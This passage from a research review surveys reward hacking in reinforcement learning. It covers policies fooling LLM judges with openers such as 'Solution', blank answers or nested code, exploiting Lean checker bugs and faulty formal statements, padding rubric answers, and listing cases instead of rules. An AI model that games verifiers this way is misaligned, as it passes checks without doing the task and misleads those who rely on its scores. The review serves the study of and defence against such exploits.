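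| Off-the-shelf, 1.5B | 49% | 68% | 23.6% | 21.7% | 57.3%, no hacking |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 62% | 73% | 29.5% | 35.0% | 55.6% at best, then collapse |
| General-verifier, 1.5B | 86% | 90% | 5.9% | 22.1% | 57.0%, no hacking |
| xVerify, 3B | 78% | 90% | 0.2% | 0.2% | No hacking |

The 55.6% score comes from the best version saved before the collapse, so it makes the run look better than it was. On the science questions, even the best version trained with the fine-tuned judge scored 35.9%, slightly below the model's 36.4% before training.

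Fine-tuning made the judge both more accurate and easier to fool, much as the more accurate of Lowd and Meek's two spam filters was easier to probe. But more accurate judges aren't always weaker. The two most accurate judges in the table survived training, and one of them, xVerify, was also the hardest to fool.

Tests with prepared tricks don't reliably predict what happens in training either. In such a test, the off-the-shelf judge accepted nearly a quarter of the empty symbols, yet the policy never exploited this. Gibberish worked about half as often on the fine-tuned judge as on the off-the-shelf one (10.6% against 20.8%), yet it became one of the policy's two main exploits. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the off-the-shelf judge's faults. If so, a stronger policy might find them.

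### Openers, blank spaces and nested code

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with a much larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B, which was given the correct answer to every problem. During training, the policy's responses shrank to under 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

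They then submitted ten such responses, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, as answers to questions from five datasets. The table shows how often judges accepted them. The second column gives each judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with people | False accepts, average | False accepts, worst case |
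|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people nearly as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted these empty answers more than four times as often. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 12.4% of the empty answers on average, but in one mathematics dataset it accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the questions. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

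The researchers trained their own remedy, Master-RM, on 160,000 ordinary examples of verdicts plus 20,000 model-written solutions that were cut to their first sentence and labelled as wrong. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data. However, Multi-sub RM, trained on the ordinary examples alone, was already hard to fool, so the truncated answers account for only the last part of the improvement.

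Both of these judges learned to output only a yes or no, as xVerify does. General-verifier, which writes out its reasoning first, was easy to fool in both studies. Huang and colleagues explain that a misleading answer can steer this written reasoning, which a bare verdict doesn't include. But Zhao and colleagues fooled the untrained Qwen2.5-72B two times in three even when they asked it for a bare verdict, so asking for one is not enough without suitable training.

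The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4% of empty symbols, which seems to contradict the table above, but their standard prompt for untrained judges left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsense. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question, the same model's false accepts fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. Perhaps a judge given the question solves it, finds that its own solution matches the key, and answers yes without considering the response. Leaving out the question helped much less on general reasoning (62.3% to 50.1%), where a judge often needs the question to interpret the answer.

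A third case involved an agent that acts on a simulated phone. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark whose verifier compares each change the agent makes with a reference. The verifier requires exact matches for items such as email identifiers and uses a language model to judge free text such as messages. In some tasks, the final message to the user was the only thing to check. When the researchers used an early version of this verifier as a reward, the agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complex code. In one example, the user asked which contact appeared most often in the calendar. The agent said it had found the answer, then printed a long series of nested "if" conditions without naming anyone, and the judge accepted it.

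Froger and colleagues stopped this by adding a check on the message's style that did not depend on the task. Honest replies to users don't need nested conditions, so the check could reject messages that contained them while wrongly rejecting few others. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those the verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model judging everything by itself.

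In all of these cases, the judge could distinguish a real answer from an empty one, and on ordinary outputs it usually did. Training moved the policy towards outputs on which the verdict depended on an opener, a symbol or code that looked complicated, so for those outputs the learned judge was a surface check. These judges also had a correct answer for comparison, which judges that score an essay against a rubric usually lack.

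### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, such as a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. **State.** Someone writes the claim in Lean: if a = 2k and b = 2m for some whole numbers k and m, then a + b is twice a whole number.
2. **Prove.** The model writes commands that tell Lean how to get from the assumptions to the claim, for example by choosing k + m as the whole number.
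3. **Expand.** Lean turns the commands into a complete record of the proof, including each rule and earlier theorem it uses.
4. **Check.** A small program called the kernel goes through the record. It confirms that each inference follows from the rules and that the last one establishes exactly the stated claim, here because 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).

Persuasive wording doesn't help a proof pass in Lean, because the kernel that checks the proof never receives it. Lean discards comments before the check, and "Let's solve this problem step by step" is not a valid command. A model can add true but useless steps, but these don't help prove the claim. If the kernel works correctly, a model can pass only by producing a valid proof of the formal statement.

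But Lean also rejects sound reasoning that skips a detail. Many arguments that a mathematician would accept earn no reward because the model can't yet spell them out in full.

DeepSeek used Lean to compute the reward when training its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. A proof earned 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*). Each round of training included 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, so Lean checked 8,192 proofs per round.

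Much larger searches followed in 2026. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported in September that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to find OpenAI's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, with a proof that Lean verified. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

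The simpler proofs are especially good evidence because they confirm Lean's verdict in a different way. A judge that accepts a curly bracket would have been useless in such a search, since some agent would soon have submitted one. But experts also closely read the statements and proofs of famous results, and nobody does this for the thousands of proofs in each round of training.

### Proving the wrong statement

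The kernel checks that a proof supports the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement means what its writer intended. In Lean, for instance, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Someone who writes "(a − b) + b = a" for natural numbers has therefore written a false statement, because the left side is 3 when a = 2 and b = 3, and even a very good model will fail to prove it.

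*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looked for such errors in five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test models. Its programs raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the collections. Of these warnings, 398 came with mechanical confirmation of the fault. The totals count the same problem again in each version, so they are not error rates.

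Some of the faults made problems impossible. Two proving models solved none of 20 problems with confirmed faults, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Other faults made problems too easy. One problem had contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows, so Lean would accept a trivial proof. In ProverBench, DeepSeek's own collection, 199 warnings concerned statements that Lean was told to assume without proof. If the claim to be proved is one of those statements, a model can "prove" it by citing it.

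The same thing has happened with a research problem, number 124 on a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of the problem that was weaker than the one Erdős had meant. Nobody noticed the difference until the system found an easy proof. An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a useful warning, but a training procedure will reward it like any other proof.

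Checking whether a formal statement matches its meaning in ordinary language takes a person or a learned judge, and using a learned judge brings back its weaknesses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to find mismatches in 92 problems. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. People can still use the flags to decide what to read first.

A policy doesn't usually write the problems, so it can only exploit faulty statements already in the training set. Each fault also tends to affect only one problem, unlike a phrase that fools a judge on every question.

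### Faults in the software around the kernel

A single loophole in the checking software can work on many problems. Ren and colleagues noticed that the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 13 university competition problems that the 671-billion-parameter version had not. The smaller model often used an unusual pair of commands about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. The researchers presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning and raised their count of solved problems from 49 to 62.

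At least some of these successes were false accepts. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace two of the small model's competition solutions, and one on another test, to a fault in older versions of Lean. The command "apply?" makes Lean search its library for a theorem that fits. If the search leaves a gap, Lean fills it with a placeholder and should warn that the proof is incomplete. The warning did not appear when there was a certain kind of mismatch between universe levels, which are labels that Lean uses to keep very large collections apart. Lean then reported success for a theorem that had not passed the normal kernel check. Cardinal numbers in Lean carry these labels, so the unusual commands probably triggered the fault. The three confirmed cases don't show how many of the 13 solutions depended on it.

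Lean's developers have since fixed the fault. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) also describes the case and argues for auditing proofs at the kernel level instead of relying only on a success message from the surrounding software.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report on another proving model, describes a similar problem caught during training. Around step 80, the share of proofs that passed rose sharply because the model had found loopholes in the checking procedure. The developers wrote a program that breaks each proof into its grammatical parts and looks for forbidden ones, then resumed training from step 80. The cheating largely stopped, and the repaired run ended with a higher share of valid proofs than the run in which the cheating continued.

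Repairs like this reject less honest work than a block on the random substitutes on Weibo would, because honest users also write those substitutes. A valid proof rarely needs a placeholder or an invented assumption, so a checker that rejects these will reject few valid proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend listing every assumption a proof relies on and banning commands that bypass the kernel. The Comparator tool now does much of this, but they note that it would not have covered the "apply?" fault.

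The kernel can contain errors too. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel error that someone had found with the help of an OpenAI model. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more errors that could have let false proofs through. OpenAI had reported these after using AI to attack the system. An OpenAI agent used one of them to prove a contradiction in two different ways, and Lean will accept a proof of any statement from a contradiction.

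Deliberate tests exposed these errors, and the developers could fix them before a policy learned to exploit them for reward. But the errors show that a search strong enough to solve famous problems can also find faults in the program that checks its solutions. The paper recommends keeping the kernel small enough for people to inspect and running each proof through a second, independent checker, so that a false proof would have to pass both.

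## Rewards for rubrics, explanations and logical rules

Most writing can't be checked against an answer key, as mathematical answers can, or by a kernel, as formal proofs can. Developers who want to reward good medical advice or a sound explanation have to use a checklist, a learned judge or a simple program as the verifier. Three studies from 2026 trained models with a weak verifier of this kind and also scored the outputs with a stronger one, so that comparing the scores could reveal when a rising reward no longer meant better work.

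### Checklists scored by a language model

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as naming at least three symptoms or advising the user to see a doctor. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share it marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubric rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on medical and science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the answers on the same criteria.

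On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects. Most of the weak judge's errors were false accepts.

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the effect of training by counting how many of the criteria newly credited to the policy at each stage were rejected by all three panel judges. With the weak judge on medical questions, all three rejected about 39% of new credits at the first checkpoint, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. It rose by a similar amount in repeat runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the strong judge, the share showed no upward trend.

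The weak judge wrongly accepted only about 10% of all medical criteria before training. The starting point of 39% is higher, probably because it covers only new credits. Many of these probably come from criteria that an answer nearly meets, and a weak judge makes most of its mistakes on those.

The weak judge's most common mistakes were of three kinds. If a criterion required an answer to recommend a test and explain why, the judge might give credit for the recommendation alone. It also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, and for statements on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The stronger judges more often checked that every part of the criterion was in the text.

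The panel's verdict is supported by an outside test, HealthBench, which scores answers to medical questions against rubrics written by doctors. With the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper's text gives the loss as a quarter). With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

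Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. In the medical run with the weak judge, the gap was smallest at step 250, the same step at which the panel's score for the policy peaked. The weak judge's score kept rising, so it gave no sign that training should stop.

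### The same decline with another model

A second team at Scale AI found a similar pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score its answers to separate questions every 20 steps. On medical questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

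Even if Claude is a harsher judge, constant harshness would lower its whole curve by the same amount, so it can't explain why that curve turns down while the other rises. The answers also changed late in training to consist largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria such as "well-organized" on any question. Every late answer to a science question reached the length limit.

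Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. They scored all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria. On science questions, this raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to about 57%, but the score still fell at least 16 points from its peak.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. Results improved further when Yang and colleagues dropped similar criteria as a block, but they did only one run per condition.

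Training with the better judge is expensive, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. One alternative is to have a strong verifier check only some of the outputs. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested this on programming problems, starting with a model that already cheated in about a quarter of its outputs. When the verifier started with the groups that had the fewest passing outputs, cheating fell close to zero within about ten steps. Checking groups in random order left cheating at 36% to 52%, even with about twice as many checks. The method worked only when a detected cheat scored lower than an ordinary failure.

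### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer, because the rubric may have no criterion that covers that answer's flaws. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without. For the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

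The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and it contained more claims, including more false ones. The rubrics encouraged this because about 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on errors or other faults it should avoid. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts that belong in a good answer, but can hardly list every way an answer might be false, irrelevant or long-winded.

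During training, the share of "should contain" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "should avoid" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The policy learned to pad its answers, much as spammers pad messages with good words. Some of the added material was correct and relevant, so this padding is harder to reject than a list of stray words.

A stronger judge solves only part of this problem. With the weak judge, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points on medical questions and 1.65 on science questions, compared with about 1 and 0.3 points with the strong judge. The remaining loss can't be due only to the judge misreading criteria, because the panel preferred the longer answers when it used the rubric.

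The size of the drop depends partly on the instructions for the ratings without a rubric. The panel was told to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A reader who mainly wants thorough coverage might rate the trained model higher, but few readers would accept more false medical claims in return for completeness.

On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. A likely reason is that the trained model's answers to these questions grew much less, from about 2,100 to 3,400 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the weaker effects on HealthBench to its rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid. That can't explain the smaller drop in these ratings, because the HealthBench rubrics played no part in the training or in the ratings without a rubric.

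Padding may also spread early because it often accompanies good answers. In their experiments with planted features, Wang and colleagues compared how often each feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. In both datasets, the model sooner exploited the features that were more closely associated with good answers. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the least closely associated feature about 360 steps after the most closely associated one. Each dataset had only three planted features, so the order could be a coincidence.

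Better judging won't add a criterion that the rubric lacks, so the rubric itself has to change. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins.

### How much evidence do three judges give?

Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel so that their results wouldn't depend on one judge's errors. This works best if the judges make different errors. If their errors are correlated, n judges give about as much evidence as

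n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With ρ at 0, three judges count as three. With ρ at 1, they count as one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using labels from 100 people per item. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the full panel on all three datasets.

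Newer models are more accurate, but their errors aren't more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

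Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong models make different mistakes. But the majority vote of all 11 was right only 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

These figures make the high internal agreement of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, 95% to 97%, less reassuring. If the panel misses the same flaws as the training judge, the policy can exploit them without lowering the panel's score. The figures don't give the panel's effective size, because they come from other tasks and mostly other models.

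A comparison with human experts is better evidence. Medical and science experts had labelled about 3,200 criteria in each subject as met or not met. On a 0-to-100 measure of agreement with these labels, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81, the strong training judge 80, and the weak one 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel agreed with the experts more than the weak judge did, but no more than the strong judge did, so we can't assume that the panel is right when it disagrees with the strong judge.

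### Explanations whose true reward a program can compute

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) needs no panel because it uses a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. Access rules allow or block an action by an AI agent, and the model has to explain the decision. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role, the destination of a message and whether the message contains passwords. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out the decision for every one.

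A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values determines the decision, whatever values the other features take. For example, if the rules block every email that contains passwords and goes to a public address, those two features are sufficient to block such an email from an intern.

- Passwords alone are not sufficient, because the rules might allow the same email to an internal address.
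- Passwords and a public address together are sufficient, because the rules block the email for any user.
- Passwords, a public address and the intern's role are also sufficient, although the role makes no difference.
- All ten features together are always sufficient. Fixing them leaves only the case that actually occurred, and its decision can't change.

A verifier that rewards sufficiency therefore gives the maximum score to any explanation that cites every feature. The researchers chose sufficiency because it is a standard measure in research on explanations.

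Their exact verifier starts from minimal reasons, which are sufficient sets that stop being sufficient if any feature is removed. In the example, the minimal reason is passwords and a public address. The verifier combines two shares into one score:

true reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of cited features that belong to a minimal reason. Recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, using whichever minimal reason gives the highest value. The verifier also deducts points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

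Arunkumar and colleagues first taught Qwen3-4B to write explanations from examples, then trained it for 150 steps with one verifier at a time while the exact verifier also scored every output. With the sufficiency verifier, the training reward reached 0.940 on 96 cases from rules the model hadn't trained on, but the true reward on these cases fell from 0.731 to 0.667, and to 0.639 in a second run. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs.

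One explanation from the end of the first sufficiency run cited eight features, including the intern's role, the lack of a login and two earlier violations. Only three of the eight mattered. The explanation had a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so its true reward was 0.55, but the sufficiency verifier gave it 1.00.

In that run, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 while the average length of the explanations fell from 65 words to 57, so a limit on length would not have prevented this padding. The exact verifier prevented it because every irrelevant feature lowers the precision.

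### Testing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also looked for a way to predict such results before training a model. They measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. A tie counts as half an error. Suppose three of the ten features matter, and a verifier that rewards sufficiency compares these explanations:

| Explanation | True reward | Sufficiency score |
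|---|---|---|
| Cites exactly the three features | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cites two of the three | 0.80 | Less than 1.00 |
| Cites all ten features | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The verifier correctly ranks the first explanation above the second. It ties the first with the third, which counts as half an error, and ranks the third above the second, which counts as a full error. Its selection error on these three pairs is 1.5/3, or 50%.

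The order in which a verifier ranks outputs matters because GRPO and similar methods compare outputs within a group. Scoring every output 0.3 too low doesn't change the comparison, but ranking a padded explanation above a partial but relevant one reinforces padding.

The audit used prepared explanations of six kinds, such as faithful, partial and padded ones, so it didn't need a trained policy. The next table shows its results beside the true reward at the end of training. The true reward started at 0.731 in every run. Where there are two values, they come from two runs.

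| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Confuses some related features | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses outdated rules, with one missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.193 | 0.692 |
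| Checks sufficiency | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | 0.714 |

All verifiers with a selection error below 0.1 improved the policy, and all those above 0.19 made it worse. Egashira and colleagues had found that a verifier's error rate didn't predict the outcome of training. Selection error is probably a better predictor here because it measures whether the verifier ranks outputs correctly.

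The verifier that checks only the decision is an exception to the pattern, since it had the highest selection error but did less harm than several others. It accepts any explanation that correctly says "blocked" or "allowed", and the policy got this right almost every time from the start. The eight outputs in a group therefore usually had the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The policy hardly got worse, but it also didn't learn to give better reasons.

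Random misreading did more harm than earlier results on random errors suggested. Plesner and colleagues had found that random error rates of up to 15% did almost no harm when a verifier judged only the outcome. Here, each of ten features has a 15% chance of being misread, so about 80% of outputs (1 − 0.85¹⁰) have at least one feature misread. The true reward in such a run collapsed to 0.083 under a less stable training procedure that did not limit the size of updates.

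The language model did well as a judge, but it only had to identify which features an explanation cited. The exact program determined whether those features mattered. This result is little evidence of how well a model would judge when it must also decide what makes an answer good, as in the rubric studies.

An audit of this kind needs test outputs whose quality is known in advance. For mathematical answers, *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) obtains them by rewriting the answer key. A verifier has certainly made an error if it rejects a rewrite that preserves the meaning or accepts one that changes it. The paper tested four verifiers this way, with 307,420 verdicts and no human labels or specialised processors. Nobody has such a simple method for medical advice, where even a small change of wording can make an answer better or worse.

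### What failed to replicate

From their first set of runs, Arunkumar and colleagues derived a formula for damage, meaning how far a policy's true reward ends up below that of a policy trained on the exact reward:

damage ≈ k × selection error × share of steps that produce an update

The factor k was 1.81 for verifiers that score explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that score them too low. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.20. But the researchers had fitted k to these same runs, so the match doesn't count as a successful prediction.

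They then rewrote the training program in different software and repeated the experiment with other settings and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten new runs, and in seven the damage was clearly larger than chance would explain. However, the damage was smaller than before, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The formula had predicted 0.311 for the first new run, but the result was 0.084.

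The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters and numerical precision, but none accounted for the difference. The policy's starting skill mattered in one case: Phi-3.5-mini showed almost no damage until the researchers gave it more practice on examples, after which the damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087. A weak model may be unable to exploit a verifier that a better model can.

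Other results held up better. For the same selection error, verifiers that scored too high again did more damage than those that scored too low, though the size of the difference was very uncertain. The verifier that checks only the decision again produced few updates, but in one of two comparable runs it did as much damage as the sufficiency verifier.

The exact reward also showed a limit on 14 real access policies, which have fewer features than the artificial rules. On five policies kept out of training, the model trained on sufficiency cited nearly every feature and had the highest average score, 0.779 against about 0.74 for the models trained on the exact reward, though the differences were within the margin of error. With so few features, citing all of them lowers precision only slightly, and the formula weights precision and recall equally. Even though the score can be computed exactly,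 people still have to decide what it should measure, and a reader who wants to know which feature caused the decision would prefer a stricter formula.

Training on the real policies was inconclusive because the untrained model was already good at the task. More than half of the steps produced no update, even with the exact reward, and no difference between verifiers was larger than chance would explain.

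### General rules and lists of cases

In the third study, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), models had to solve puzzles by finding a general rule that explains why some trains travel east and others west. If train0 has a red car and travels east, while train1 has a blue car and travels west, a good answer is "a train travels east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed each train's direction, as in "train0 travels east, train1 travels west".

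A simple verifier applies the answer to the given trains and checks their directions. The list passes because it repeats the right directions, although it contains no rule. Comparing the answer with a model solution wouldn't work well, because a correct rule can have many forms. Helff and colleagues therefore rename the objects and check the same answer again:

1. The model writes one answer using the original names.
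2. The verifier applies it to train0 and train1. Both the rule and the list give the right directions.
3. The verifier renames train0 to t1 and train1 to t2, and gives the cars new names too. The colours and directions stay the same.
4. It applies the unchanged answer to the renamed trains. The rule still works, because t1 has a red car. The list fails, because it says nothing about t1.

An answer that passes the second step but fails the fourth is a shortcut. The test needs only the model's answer, so it also works on models whose internal workings are secret. *LGMT* (2026) uses the same kind of renaming to test how reliably language models reason, since renaming should never change a logical conclusion.

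Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 of them in the hardest group. For that group, the table shows the share each model would appear to have solved without the renaming test, calculated from the paper's counts, and the share it solved under the test.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest puzzles, without renaming | Hardest puzzles, with renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
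| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 68% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 77% | 3% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 13 | 5% | 2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% | 1% |

GPT-5 nano would look like the best model on the hardest puzzles without renaming, but it solved almost none of them with renaming. Some shortcuts were harder to spot than a plain list. For example, GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a rule, but its conditions were the names of individual cars.

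Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the models they class as trained without RLVR used shortcuts, but neither did OLMo 3 32B, which was trained with it. They also had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. Comparing OLMo 3 with OLMo 3.1 is more informative, because OLMo 3.1 had the same kind of training for longer and produced 13 shortcuts.

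The strongest evidence comes from the training experiment, which used two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, each trained for about 500 steps, one with the simple verifier and one with the renaming test. In the copy trained with the simple verifier, the scores with and without renaming rose together until about step 250. The score without renaming, which was the training reward, then kept rising while the score with renaming levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. In the copy trained with the renaming test, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

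The two runs differed only in the verifier, so the simple verifier very probably caused the shortcuts, although with only one run of each kind, the difference could be due to chance. Listing the trains works on every puzzle, and Li and colleagues expect training to amplify loopholes of this kind.

The renaming test adds the requirement that an answer must not depend on names, much as the exact verifier for explanations adds a penalty for irrelevant features. Both additions take little compute and work however the model words its answer, but a stricter rubric judge can only enforce the criteria that somebody has written down. The simple verifier made no mistakes about the directions of the trains, so applying the same check more carefully, as the strong judge does in the rubric study, would not have helped.

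The renaming test would still miss a list that describes the trains instead of naming them, because renaming doesn't change their colours or lengths. A model could write that a train travels east if it has one short red car and two long blue ones, or three green cars, and so on until it has covered every eastbound train. Testing the answer on trains the model hasn't seen would expose most such lists, since a new eastbound train would rarely match any of the descriptions.

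## Which defences against evaders carry over to reward functions

Spam defences worked when evading them made spammers lose money, time or readers. A policy in training has none of these to lose, so a defence that relied on such losses fails as a reward function unless something else makes cheating harder. Research on strategic classification covers the general problem, modelling the people a verifier judges as players who change their features whenever they would gain more than they lose.

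### When faking pays

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a feature, such as a reference that supports a claim. In the same units, inventing a reference takes 0.2 of effort and finding a real one takes 0.6. Faking leaves a gain of 0.8 and real work a gain of 0.4, so everyone fakes. Raising the reward to 10 doesn't help, because the gains become 9.8 and 9.4. If the designer raises the effort of faking to 0.7, faking leaves a gain of only 0.3, and real work becomes the better choice. Reducing the effort of real work below 0.2 would have the same effect.

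Spot checks can also make real work earn more than faking. If the designer catches a share p of the fakes and gives them no reward, a fake earns 0.8 − p on average, and real work is better once p exceeds 0.4. If each detected fake also incurs a penalty of 1, a fake earns 0.8 − 2p on average, and the threshold falls to 0.2.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a "Jury", which publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant", who may pay to change some features before being judged. Its example is a school that admits children by the number of books in their homes, which predicts success at school until parents start buying books that nobody reads. The Jury can respond with a stricter threshold. Suppose every family would buy up to 50 extra books for a place, and the school wants families that would own at least 60 anyway. The school should require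 110, because a family with 60 will buy 50 more and get in, while a family with 59 would need 51 and will give up.

The threshold works because books cost money. If they were free, every family could meet any threshold. The threshold is also wasteful, since deserving families have to buy 50 useless books.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assumed a penalty to the spammer for each change to a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, carries a large penalty because the message then loses its purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the assumed penalties were partly wrong.

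In their game, every change counts as gaming, but the designer wants some changes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. An hour of study adds 2 points each to the test and the homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test only, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework only.

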